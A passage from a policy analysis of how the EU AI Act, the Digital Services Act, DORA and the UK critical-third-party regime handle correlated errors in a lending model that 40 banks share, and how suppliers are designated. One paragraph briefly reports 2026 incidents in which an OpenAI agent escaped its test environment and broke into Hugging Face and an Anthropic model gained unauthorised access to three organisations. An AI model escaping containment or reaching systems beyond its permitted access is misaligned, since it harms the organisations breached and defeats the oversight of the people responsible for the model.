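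The AI Office could encourage this without new legislation. Developers must consider relevant information from the Office and the Act's scientific panel when they list possible risks. If either published a warning about shared errors in lending, a developer that had signed the Code would have to consider the subject in its analysis.

A developer could still conclude that correlated error is not a systemic risk. Where the Code's list of risks is unclear, developers must interpret it in light of the Act's definition, which ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. The European Commission also describes the chapter as relevant only to "the small number of providers of the most advanced models". Under the broad reading, a willing developer could treat correlated error as a systemic risk, and the Commission could press others to do so. It is much less certain that a developer would break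 the law if it considered lending errors and decided to leave them out.

### Would the lending error be a serious incident?

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of several listed harms. The lending case has to meet each part of this definition to count as a serious incident.

A system can have an *incident or malfunction* without ceasing to work. A tool that estimates a 2% chance of default when the true figure is 4% is malfunctioning in the ordinary sense of the word. The developer could argue that this is normal error because every forecasting model is wrong about some groups, but that argument is weaker here because the previous version was more accurate.

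The phrase "of an AI system" refers here to each bank's loan software, because the Act distinguishes a model from the systems built on it. The Code addresses this distinction through a test of whether the involvement of the developer's model led to the harm.

The faulty update must "directly or indirectly" lead to harm, so an indirect link is enough even though bank staff make the final decisions on some loans. The harm must also have happened. Until borrowers default, the update is at most what the Code calls a "near miss", which developers must consider in their risk assessments but don't have to report separately.

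*One of the listed harms.* There are four groups:

- Death or serious harm to health. The lending case involves neither, at least directly.
- Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Even if banks count as critical infrastructure, they continue to operate normally.
- A breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. This could apply if the error led to unlawful discrimination, but the lending case does not specify who the affected borrowers are.
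- Serious harm to property or the environment. This is the most promising category, but the Act does not make clear whether "property" includes money lost on bad loans or only things such as buildings and equipment.

Even if lost money counts, the harm must be serious. Suppose each of the 40 banks has lent €200 million to the affected borrowers and charged 1% too little for the risk. Each loses about €2 million, which a medium-sized bank can absorb, but together they lose €80 million. The definition has no rule on whether to add up losses that have the same cause. The Code allows a developer to combine "multiple similar serious incidents" in one report, but each one must already be serious.

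A silent, widespread error could therefore qualify, but only on a broad reading of "property" and probably only if someone adds the losses together. If it does, the developer has 15 days to report it under the Code. Other harms have shorter deadlines: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Each period starts when the developer learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved. In the lending case, that might be a year or more after the update.

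The final report must include a root-cause analysis of the outputs that led to the harm. This analysis would be very useful to the other banks, but the report goes to the authorities, and the Code does not require the developer to send it to customers.

### What the Commission can do about a model on the market

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai, lists the Commission's powers under the Act. The Commission can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), require corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

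Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk when an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply. The powers do not depend on an outage or an attack, so the Commission could in principle use them against a model that runs normally but gives wrong answers. It would first have to learn of the error and judge it serious enough to act on.

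The Commission has so far used its powers mainly to request information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and asked developers of systemic-risk models additional questions about Article 55. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that more than thirty developers received requests, with one track covering safety and another covering copyright and transparency.

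The summer's hacks by AI agents soon dominated this work. OpenAI's agent had escaped its testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman told a journalist who asked about the OpenAI incident that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, the Commission sent both companies requests for information about the incidents.

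In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. There was no sign that the Commission had restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model.

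Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, listed "monitoring how models are used" among the subjects of the Commission's requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). This could help find shared errors. If developers have to know how customers use their models, they may notice that many banks use the same one for lending. The Commission's own capacity to investigate is limited, however. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

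### Separate duties for credit scoring

The Act's high-risk rules for credit scoring cover systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, so they do not apply to a tool that scores only companies. If the affected borrowers in the lending case are small businesses, these rules do not cover the banks' software.

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, the amending regulation of July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products, as 高 reported. Under Article 111, a system already in use when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore install a scoring tool before December 2027 and remain outside the rules for years.

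Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate and to perform consistently throughout its life. The instructions for use must state how accurate it is and by what measure. Article 72 requires the system's provider, meaning the company that puts it on the market or into service under its own name, to collect and analyse data on how it performs after release. These rules directly address wrong answers, unlike most of the duties in the Code. If a system understates default risk, that is a problem of accuracy, even if nobody has misused the software and it never goes offline.

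But each provider tests its own system. A bank that builds a scoring tool on a general-purpose model is the provider of that tool, so 40 banks with their own tools would have 40 accuracy statements and 40 monitoring plans. Each bank could meet its target despite the fault. If the affected borrowers are 5% of a bank's applicants, an error of two percentage points in their estimated default risk changes the average estimate for all applicants by only 0.1 percentage points. A breakdown by type of borrower would be more likely to reveal the problem, but the bank would have to choose the right groups.

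Whether anyone would trace the fault to the model depends on what the banks share. If all 40 had bought the same finished scoring tool, Article 20 would require its provider to correct it and inform the banks that use it. If they share only the underlying model, each bank is responsible for its own tool. A bank that finds the fault can correct its software, and Article 20 does not require it to warn competitors that built different tools on the same model.

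Information can travel back to the developer in several ways. Article 25 requires a system's provider to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. A national authority that cannot complete an investigation because it lacks information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office for help. According to Mätzler, the Office has also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on general-purpose models. These arrangements could help once someone suspects the model. In the lending case, the first bank to notice the losses might instead blame its own data or a weak economy.

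Providers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents. The definition in Article 3(49) applies here too, so the same doubts about financial losses arise. Under Article 73, providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws have to report only breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. If a bank's duties under financial law count as equivalent, it would not have to report the lending losses under the AI Act.

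### The four questions in the lending case

1. Does the trigger pick out shared models? The duties in Article 55 apply if the banks happen to share a model that is already in the systemic-risk tier. The high-risk rules will apply to scoring tools for individual borrowers from December 2027, but they take no account of whether several tools run on the same model.

2. Does anyone have to look for shared errors? The developer has to look if it has identified them as a systemic risk. Each bank has to check the accuracy of its own tool once the high-risk rules apply to it. Nobody has to compare default estimates across the 40 banks, and the developer has no specific duty to run both versions of the model on the same borrowers.

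3. Does anyone have to report them? Possibly, once the losses are large enough and if they count as harm to property. Even then, a report to the authorities may not reach the other banks until someone decides to warn them.

4. Does the remedy work when the service is running but wrong? Yes, because the Commission can ask the developer to correct or withdraw a model that is still online. Withdrawing the whole model would cause an outage for every business that depends on it, so it would usually be better to restore the previous version. Neither step repairs the loans that the banks have already made, and Article 93 does not require the developer to help the banks find them.

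## User-number thresholds in the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online services, applies its strictest duties to services with the most users. A search engine or an online platform, such as a social network or marketplace, qualifies if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and the European Commission designates it. It does not need advanced capabilities. But under the AI Act, having 10,000 business users is only one factor the Commission weighs.

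The threshold equals about 10% of the EU's population. According to Recital 76 (in the Council of the EU's copy of the law), once a service reaches a significant share of the population, its risks "may have a disproportionate impact in the Union". Under Article 33 (in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*), the Commission must adjust the threshold if the population changes by at least 5%.

### Counting users

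A person counts as a user of a search engine after submitting a query and seeing the results. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023), a non-binding guide from its staff, says the person does not need an account. Someone who uses both the website and the app should be counted once where possible, although companies do not have to track people to remove duplicates. Companies may exclude bots they can identify.

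At least every six months, each company must publish its average monthly number of users over the previous six months. If a service grows by 6 million users a month, from 30 million to 60 million, its six-month average is 45 million, so a fast-growing service can be well past the 45 million threshold before it qualifies.

The DSA counts the users of each service separately, which is a weakness when several services share a model. Suppose five companies build assistants on the same model, and each assistant has 20 million EU users who use none of the others. An error in the model could reach 100 million people, but none of the assistants would meet the threshold. The reach measure that Röttger and colleagues proposed for the AI Act would add these users together, because it counts users by model.

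The threshold can also miss a service that dominates a small country. If every adult in Portugal used the same assistant, it would have fewer than 10 million users, but it could affect a Portuguese election more than a service with 45 million users spread across the EU.

### Why ChatGPT counts as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine". It was the first AI chatbot to receive this status, as Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reported. The decision relied on the figure that OpenAI had published for ChatGPT's search feature, an average of 159.1 million monthly users in the six months to March 2026. OpenAI's figures before and since show how quickly the number has grown:

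| Period ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The latest figure comes from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page, and the two oldest come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. For comparison, Google Search has 364 million users and Bing has 119 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Companies report these numbers themselves, and the Commission publishes them without endorsing how they were calculated.

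OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that it had passed the threshold, but the extra duties apply only from January 2027, four months after designation. For most of those 15 months, its assistant, with well over 100 million users in the EU, was subject only to the DSA's general duties for search engines.

The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. The European Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that meets this definition because it responds to queries "including by searching the web". Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had already argued for this reading in February. Since the definition allows any format, a written answer can be a search result.

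The harder part of the definition is "intermediary". Marco Bassini, a legal scholar at Tilburg University, points out in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* that an intermediary is supposed to be essentially neutral towards other people's content, but a chatbot generates most of its output itself. Before the designation, Joan Barata, a visiting law professor in Porto, said that ChatGPT did not seem to fit any of the DSA's three main categories of service, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*.

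The Commission's reading is convincing when ChatGPT searches the web and summarises what it finds. It is weaker when the model answers from what it learned in training, because there are then no websites for it to act as an intermediary between. No court had ruled on the question by February 2026, and there was no sign of a legal challenge to the designation by early December.

There was also no sign by then that the Commission had designated another AI assistant in its own right. It can still apply the Act to AI features inside services that it has already designated. PPC Land reports that in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok, the assistant built into the social network X. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, are part of Google Search, which is also a designated service.

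### Which parts of ChatGPT the designation covers

Many people use ChatGPT without searching the web, and it is unclear whether the new duties apply to those conversations. Drawing on reporting by Politico, Stan (2026) explains in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the DSA should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not when the user discusses whom to vote for.

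The Commission has designated only parts of some other services. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking but not its messaging. But the paper also suggests a way to include ordinary conversations with ChatGPT. Article 34 requires a designated company to assess risks from its service "and its related systems", and the chat function could be a related system of the search function. The Commission's announcement gives this argument some support, because in it the Commission claims investigative powers over "any related system" where applicable.

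Without that broader reading, if two users received the same wrong answer from the same model, the DSA might cover only the user whose question triggered a web search.

### Risk assessments, audits and data access

A designated company must assess the systemic risks of its service at least once a year. It must also do so before it introduces a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The DSA lists four categories:

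- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, media pluralism and consumer protection
- negative effects on elections, public debate and public security
- negative effects on public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being, as well as gender-based violence

Article 34 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022) covers systemic risks that stem from "the design or functioning" of a service or from its use. A risk can therefore qualify even when the service is online and nobody is abusing it. Companies can judge how serious a risk is by considering how many people it affects, whether the harm is irreversible and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation.

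The company must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks. The recitals suggest testing and adapting algorithms, and making authoritative sources more visible. They also say companies should cooperate when several services share a risk. Cooperation would be useful if assistants from different developers made the same mistake because they had learned from the same faulty source.

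Each year, independent auditors check whether the company has complied. They can inspect its data and premises and question its staff. Their opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless it is "positive", they recommend changes, and the company has one month to explain how it will make them or justify not making them. Within three months of receiving the audit report, the company must publish it along with its risk assessment and its measures, but it can withhold confidential information.

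An audit of this kind examines how well a company manages its risks. An auditor could criticise OpenAI if it never tested its answers about elections, but does not have to check the answers one by one.

Outside researchers are better placed to find particular errors. Under Article 40, they can apply for access to a company's internal data to study systemic risks or the measures against them. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The national regulator where the company is based (for ChatGPT, Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán) decides on the application. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, for example because the request would expose trade secrets.

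A research team could use this route to request a sample of ChatGPT's answers about voting, with personal details removed, and look for mistakes that recur across users. More researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, have a separate right to collect publicly accessible data, but it is less useful here because most conversations with an assistant are private. The procedure for internal data has started slowly in Germany, where PPC Land reports that the regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025 and that researchers withdrew six of them.

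### When millions of people get the same wrong answer

Suppose that, a week before an election, ChatGPT tells people in one country that they can register to vote until Friday, but registration closes on Wednesday. If a million people ask and 2% register too late because they relied on the answer, 20,000 people lose their vote, even though there was no outage and nobody tried to manipulate the election.

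This error fits the DSA's list well because it stems from the functioning of the service and harms an electoral process. It also affects many people, who cannot vote again once the election is over. A wrong medical answer can also qualify. If ChatGPT overstated the safe dose of a common painkiller for children, the error would endanger public health, minors and physical well-being.

OpenAI would have to consider such errors in its risk assessment and take steps against them. It could ask each new version of the model the same questions about deadlines and doses in every EU language and compare the answers with official sources. It could also show users the election authority's page. The DSA doesn't prescribe these tests or require OpenAI to notify the authorities or warn users when it discovers such an error. A routine model update also may not count as a new feature that requires a fresh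 assessment.

Enforcement would come too late to save the 20,000 votes. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but its cases are slow. It designated the online marketplace Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the risks of illegal products, according to PPC Land. Still, the case shows that a poor risk assessment alone can lead to a large fine, which gives companies a reason to look for errors in advance.

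In a public health or security crisis, the Commission can require designated services to act urgently if the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators, recommends it. If ChatGPT gave dangerous advice about treatments during a pandemic, this power might get it corrected quickly. A mistaken registration deadline would probably not count as a crisis, because recital 91 refers to events such as wars, terrorism, natural disasters and pandemics.

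### Does "systemic risk" include inaccuracy?

One could object that the DSA was meant to address services that spread other people's content, and design choices that make harmful content travel further or keep users hooked, rather than accuracy. PPC Land's *Systemic risk* says the duty attaches "to the machinery, not to individual posts". Regulators' work has had a similar focus. The Polish regulator UKE's summary, *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks*, mentions illegal content, dangerous products, the protection of minors and addictive use. On this view, a wrong registration deadline is an ordinary factual mistake, and treating it as a systemic risk would make the Commission responsible for judging what is true.

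The distinction between a company's systems and its users' posts makes sense for a social network, where a user writes a false post and the company's algorithm decides how many people see it. In an AI assistant, the same system writes the answer and delivers it to everyone who asks, so if it gives a million people the wrong deadline, the fault lies in the company's system. The company also decides, when designing the assistant, whether it checks an official source, expresses doubt or answers without looking anything up.

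The DSA's text supports this reply. Article 34 refers to a service's "functioning" as well as its design, and under recital 84, companies should consider lawful information that contributes to the listed risks, including "misleading or deceptive content". Vermeulen and Lemoine likewise argue that a model's design affects the reliability of the information it gives to millions of users, and that Article 34 allows regulators to examine this.

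The objection still sets a limit, because an error poses a systemic risk only if it threatens one of the interests on the list. An assistant that gives everyone the wrong date for a medieval battle poses no such risk. Even for health and elections, a company must manage the risk of widespread errors, but it can comply and still give some wrong answers. The Commission would not need to settle difficult disputes about truth to enforce this duty, since election authorities publish their deadlines and medicines regulators approve dosing instructions. It would have much more trouble with contested political claims, where the law also requires particular care for freedom of expression.

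### The lending case

The DSA does not apply to the model that the 40 banks share. The model estimates default risk inside the banks' own software, so it is neither a search engine nor a platform that shows content to the public. Loan applicants don't count as users under the DSA, however many there are.

It would make little difference if the model came from OpenAI, because the Commission designated ChatGPT, and the banks buy access to a model for use in their own products. Nothing in the Commission's announcement suggests that OpenAI must assess all the risks created by a model behind both ChatGPT and the banks' software. One could argue that such a model is a "related system" of ChatGPT and that OpenAI therefore has this duty, but that would turn a law about online services into a law about every use of the models behind them.

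The DSA's list of risks also omits financial stability and losses at banks. Consumer protection comes closest, but the affected borrowers pay too little for their loans, and lenders bear the first losses. If loan officers instead typed their questions into ChatGPT's search feature, they would count among its 185.6 million users and get answers from a designated service. Even then, the DSA wouldn't clearly require OpenAI to look for errors that mainly harm banks.

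The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) describes the largest services as those "with the widest reach and therefore the most potential for impact". Inferring impact from reach is reasonable for public information, where each additional user is another person who may believe a wrong answer. But the banks' model helps decide who can borrow and at what price, so its total of only 40 customers is a poor guide to its potential impact.

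## How a technology supplier to finance is declared critical

Under DORA, European authorities look at how many financial firms depend on a technology supplier, how important those firms are, and how easily they could switch. They then declare some suppliers "critical" and oversee them directly. Because DORA measures shares of an industry, forty banks relying on one supplier matter far more than they would under a law that counts members of the public. The UK has a similar regime with fewer fixed rules. Both regimes designate companies, but a model that many banks share may reach them under another company's name.

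### What financial firms record about their suppliers

Since January 2025, DORA has required banks, insurers, exchanges and most other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for technology services. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) sets the format, which is a group of linked tables showing who supplies each service, its type, which of the firm's functions it supports and what it costs. A supplier with a direct contract has rank 1, its subcontractor has rank 2, and so on.

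A firm must list every direct supplier. It has to list subcontractors only if they "effectively underpin" a service that supports a critical or important function, with a small exception for services bought within a corporate group. DORA counts a function as critical or important if disrupting it would materially harm the firm's finances or services, or if performing it badly or not at all would put the firm in breach of its licence or of financial law.

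Three EU agencies, known collectively as the European Supervisory Authorities, use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical. One covers banking, another insurance and pensions, and the third (ESMA) securities markets. Their *Final report on draft ITS on Register of Information* (2024) gives proportionality as the reason for asking for less information about other functions.

For critical functions, the firm also grades its reliance on each service, from "not significant" to "full reliance", based on what would happen if the service stopped. A bank that prices loans with an AI model but could return to its old scoring method within an hour could reasonably report low reliance. The scale does not measure the effect of wrong estimates, which over a year could cost the bank far more than an hour without the model.

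### From four criteria to numbers

The European Union's *Article 31 Designation of critical ICT third-party service providers* (2022) gives four criteria, all of which the authorities must consider:

- the effect on the "stability, continuity or quality" of financial services if the supplier suffered a large-scale operational failure
- the importance of its customers, especially banks whose collapse could damage the wider system
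- how far firms rely on it for critical or important functions, whether directly or through subcontractors
- its substitutability, meaning whether real alternatives exist and how hard it would be to move data and work to them

The criterion covers "quality" only after "a large scale operational failure to provide its services". It therefore does not cover wrong answers in the lending case, because the model provides its service throughout.

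The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) turns these criteria into a two-step test. Step 1 consists of numerical tests that count only customers using the supplier for critical or important functions. Suppliers that pass these tests go on to a more detailed assessment in step 2.

| Criterion | Step 1: numbers | Step 2: judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic impact | Serves at least 10% of the firms in one category, such as banks, and those firms hold at least 10% of the category's assets | How badly firms would suffer if the service stopped, and dependence on the same subcontractors |
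| Important customers | Serves one global systemically important bank, three other systemically important banks, or one of those with a score above 3,000; a similar test covers other systemic firms | How far these customers depend on each other |
| Critical functions | No separate test | Whether the service itself is critical to firms' activities |
| Substitutability | At least 10% of the firms in one category have no alternative supplier, or would find it highly difficult to move | Whether real alternatives exist, even partial ones |

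To pass the test for other systemic firms, a supplier must serve at least one systemic clearing house, exchange, securities depository or trade repository, or at least three systemic firms of other kinds. It is unclear whether a supplier must pass both this test and the one for banks. Article 1 of the regulation requires a supplier to meet "all" the step 1 tests, which suggests it needs important customers both inside and outside banking. But recital 5 refers to systemically important banks "or" other systemic firms. The answer could decide whether an AI developer that sells only to banks qualifies as critical.

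The percentages suit the lending case much better than the AI Act's threshold of 10,000 business users. Forty banks out of 100 is four times the required share, and the asset test gives large banks more weight than small ones. But both shares must reach 10%. If a supplier's only customers were the five largest banks in a country with 100 banks, and those five held 60% of all assets, the supplier would pass the asset test but fail the test on the number of banks.

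### Notice, objection and decision

After the authorities collect the registers and assess the suppliers, one of the three agencies becomes "Lead Overseer" for each critical supplier. This is the agency responsible for the customers that together hold the most assets. It notifies the supplier of the result of the assessment, and the supplier has six weeks to reply with a reasoned statement. The Lead Overseer must consider the statement and can ask for more information within 30 days of receiving it.

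The three agencies then decide jointly, on the recommendation of a forum of supervisors. They notify the supplier of the designation, and oversight begins within a month. The supplier must tell its financial customers that it has been designated. A designated supplier based outside the EU must set up a subsidiary there within 12 months, or EU financial firms can no longer use it.

Some suppliers are exempt from designation however many firms depend on them. These include companies that serve only their own corporate group and suppliers that work in a single EU country for firms active only there. Financial firms that sell technology to other financial firms are also exempt, and this exemption is more relevant to shared models. If a large bank built a credit model and sold it to 39 rivals, the authorities could not designate that bank, and its existing supervisors would have to deal with the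 risk.

A supplier that is not on the list can also ask to join it, and the authorities must decide within six months. The European Commission's (2025) rules for these applications require enough detail to show that the supplier is critical under the same criteria. But Recital 77 of DORA describes this option as being for critical suppliers that the criteria do not capture automatically, so it is unclear how far an applicant could fall short of the numerical thresholds and still be accepted.

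### The first EU list

The authorities published their first list on 18 November 2025. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 companies, which fall roughly into six groups:

| Main business | Companies |
|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle |
| IT services and consulting | Accenture, Capgemini, IBM, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services |
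| Telecoms and networks | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
| Data centres | Equinix, InterXion |
| Financial data and software | Bloomberg, Fidelity National Information Services, LSEG Data and Risk |
| Business software | SAP |

ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) says that the listed providers serve financial firms "of all types and sizes". *DORA*, a post by the law firm Morgan Lewis, argues that some companies outside the list could also meet the criteria. It cites global outages, including one on the day the list came out, as evidence that financial firms depend on a wider set of suppliers.

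The list includes Google and Microsoft, which develop their own AI models, but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The authorities must update the list every year. By early December 2026 there was no sign of a second list.

Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the agencies' joint oversight under DORA, said AI companies had shown interest in joining the regime. The officials gave no timetable, and PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) reported only that the law "could eventually reach" such companies.

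Morgan Lewis suggests that a supplier may have a commercial reason to want designation, even though it brings more oversight. Designation gives banks some assurance about the supplier, which may use this to argue that its customers need to do fewer checks of their own. This could help an AI developer sell to cautious banks.

### The UK test and the first four designations

In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, usually on the recommendation of the financial regulators. These are the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers.

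Section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 sets the test for declaring a supplier critical. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), a supplier can qualify if disruption or failure of its services could affect the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how material the services are to essential activities, and the number and type of firms that use them. The law sets no percentages, so the Treasury could designate a supplier that serves only 4% of banks if its failure would be dangerous enough, and could decide not to designate one that serves 40%.

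This flexibility also meant that nothing forced the Treasury to decide early. The regime's final rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had not designated any supplier. On 20 January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, published a report on AI in financial services. It recommended that the Treasury designate "the major AI and cloud providers" by the end of 2026, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026). The Committee also called for AI stress tests.

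The Treasury replied in April that it expected to make its first designation decisions "by the end of this year". The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) lists the designated companies, which belong to the Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle groups. All four groups are also on the EU list, three of them through the same legal entity.

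In a letter to the Committee, the Treasury described the four as the largest cloud providers to the UK financial sector. The designations fulfilled only half of the Committee's recommendation, because the Treasury had not designated a specialist AI developer. The Committee's chair, Meg Hillier, welcomed the decision and said "there may come a time" when the government needs to consider specific AI firms. The Treasury expects to designate more suppliers, but intends to cover "only a small number".

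One reason to return to the question is that the Mills Review, which the FCA commissioned, expects much of financial services' critical infrastructure to run on AI by 2030 and says that concentration among model providers may become a more important source of risk. The regulators will also have better information by then, because new rules will require firms to report on their use of third parties from 18 March 2027. These reports should help the regulators identify candidates for designation.

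### A model that 40% of banks use

Suppose the EU has 1,000 banks, and 400 of them use a model from a company that sells only AI models. Of these, 80 have a contract with the developer and 320 buy access through a cloud company. Most use the model to summarise documents or help programmers. In each group, one in ten uses it for a critical or important function such as approving loans. Would the developer meet the EU's numerical tests for being declared critical?

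- Systemic impact: only the critical uses count, so the developer has 8 + 32 = 40 relevant customers, or 4% of all banks. It fails, even if those 40 hold 30% of all bank assets.
- Important customers: if one of the 40 is a global systemically important bank, the developer passes the part of the test that covers banks.
- Substitutability: even if all 40 would find it highly difficult to switch, they are still only 4% of banks. The developer fails again.

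The developer therefore does not qualify, although two in five banks use its models. That result is reasonable if the concern is an outage, because staff at 360 banks that lose a tool for summarising documents can read the documents themselves. For critical use to reach 10% of all banks, 100 of the 400 users would have to rely on the model for critical functions.

The developer could still qualify through another type of financial firm, because it needs to meet the thresholds in only one category. In a category with 15 members, two customers would exceed the 10% share of firms, but they would also need to hold 10% of the category's assets.

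The calculation so far assumes that the registers name the developer every time they should. Write c for the share of the 400 banks that use the model for critical functions, and v for the share of those buying through a cloud company whose registers name the developer. One fifth of users buy directly and four fifths do not, so the share of all banks that the authorities can count is

0.4 × c × (0.2 + 0.8v)

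| Users with a critical use (c) | Developer always named (v = 1) | Named half the time (v = 0.5) | Never named (v = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| 25% | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| 50% | 20% | 12% | 4% |
| 100% | 40% | 24% | 8% |

The last row is the most worrying. All 400 banks now rely on the model for critical work, but if the banks that get it through cloud companies never name the developer, the authorities see only the 80 direct contracts. They then calculate a share of 8%, so the developer falls below the threshold even though its actual share of 40% is four times the threshold.

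### Why a register can leave the developer out

Under the rules, a bank that uses a model for a non-critical purpose normally records only the cloud company, not the model's developer. This omission doesn't affect the percentages, which exclude non-critical uses, but it means the registers cannot show how widely a model has spread through banks before they start to use it for something important.

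For critical uses, whether a bank should list the model's developer in its register depends largely on who runs the model. If the cloud company passes each request on to the developer's computers, the service stops whenever those computers do, so the bank should list the developer as a subcontractor. If the cloud company runs a copy of the model on its own machines, the developer's computers could be down for a week without affecting the bank. A bank might reasonably conclude that the developer does not need to be in the register. But the developer still writes the updates, and a fault in one of them would reach the bank through the cloud company.

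The register rules are ambiguous about which subcontractors must be recorded. Recital 6 covers those that underpin a critical service, "including" those whose disruption would impair its security or continuity. That suggests a developer could underpin a service in other ways, for example by determining what answers the service gives. But the instructions for the supply chain table introduce the same test with "i.e.", which makes disruption the whole definition. A bank that follows the instructions will probably apply the narrower test.

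Long supply chains make an AI developer harder to record. A bank may buy loan software from a specialist vendor, which runs the software through a cloud company that offers the developer's model. The developer is at rank 3 if each company in the chain has a contract only with the next. The bank can record the developer only if someone tells the bank about it.

In the lending case, suppose all 40 banks treat estimating default risk as a critical function, since it is central to lending. If the three cloud companies divide these banks almost evenly, each serves 13 or 14 of the country's 100 banks and passes the 10% test on this business alone. The developer whose model all 40 banks use would count as serving 40% of the country's banks if they name it and none if they don't.

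DORA can still apply to resold models. Article 31 explicitly counts indirect reliance through subcontractors, and the Commission's regulation says the authorities should assess subcontractors and, where appropriate, designate them. The authorities may also use information from outside the registers, so they could ask the three cloud companies, which they already oversee, which models banks use for lending. If they knew to look, they could fill the gap in the routine data without a change in the law.

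### Many models on one cloud, one model on many clouds

Even a complete count of suppliers would not show how many banks share a model, because one cloud company may offer dozens of models and several cloud companies may offer the same one. In one imaginary country, 100 banks all use the same cloud company but are split evenly among five models. In another, 100 banks are split evenly among five cloud companies but all use the same model, which each company runs on its own machines.

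| | One cloud, five models | Five clouds, one model |
|---|---|---|
| Banks that lose service if one cloud company fails | 100 | 20 |
| Banks that get wrong answers if one model is faulty | 20 | 100 |
| Largest cloud company's share of banks | 100% | 20% |

The second country is much less exposed to outages than the first, but more exposed to correlated error. A regulator that looked only at cloud companies would worry about the first country and think the second much safer.

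A bank that plans for a supplier's failure can overlook its dependence on a single AI model. In November 2026 the European Central Bank recommended that financial firms map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers, prepare fallbacks across several suppliers and regions, and monitor models more closely, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*. A second cloud company would protect a bank if the first went down, but if both offer the same model, the bank would get the same wrong estimate from either.

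Designating AI developers as well as cloud companies would let the authorities see more of the companies on which banks indirectly depend. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, more financial firms used OpenAI's models than Amazon's cloud, yet Amazon is on both lists and OpenAI is on neither. This comparison exaggerates what the lists leave out, because the survey measures how many firms use a supplier, not how much they depend on it.

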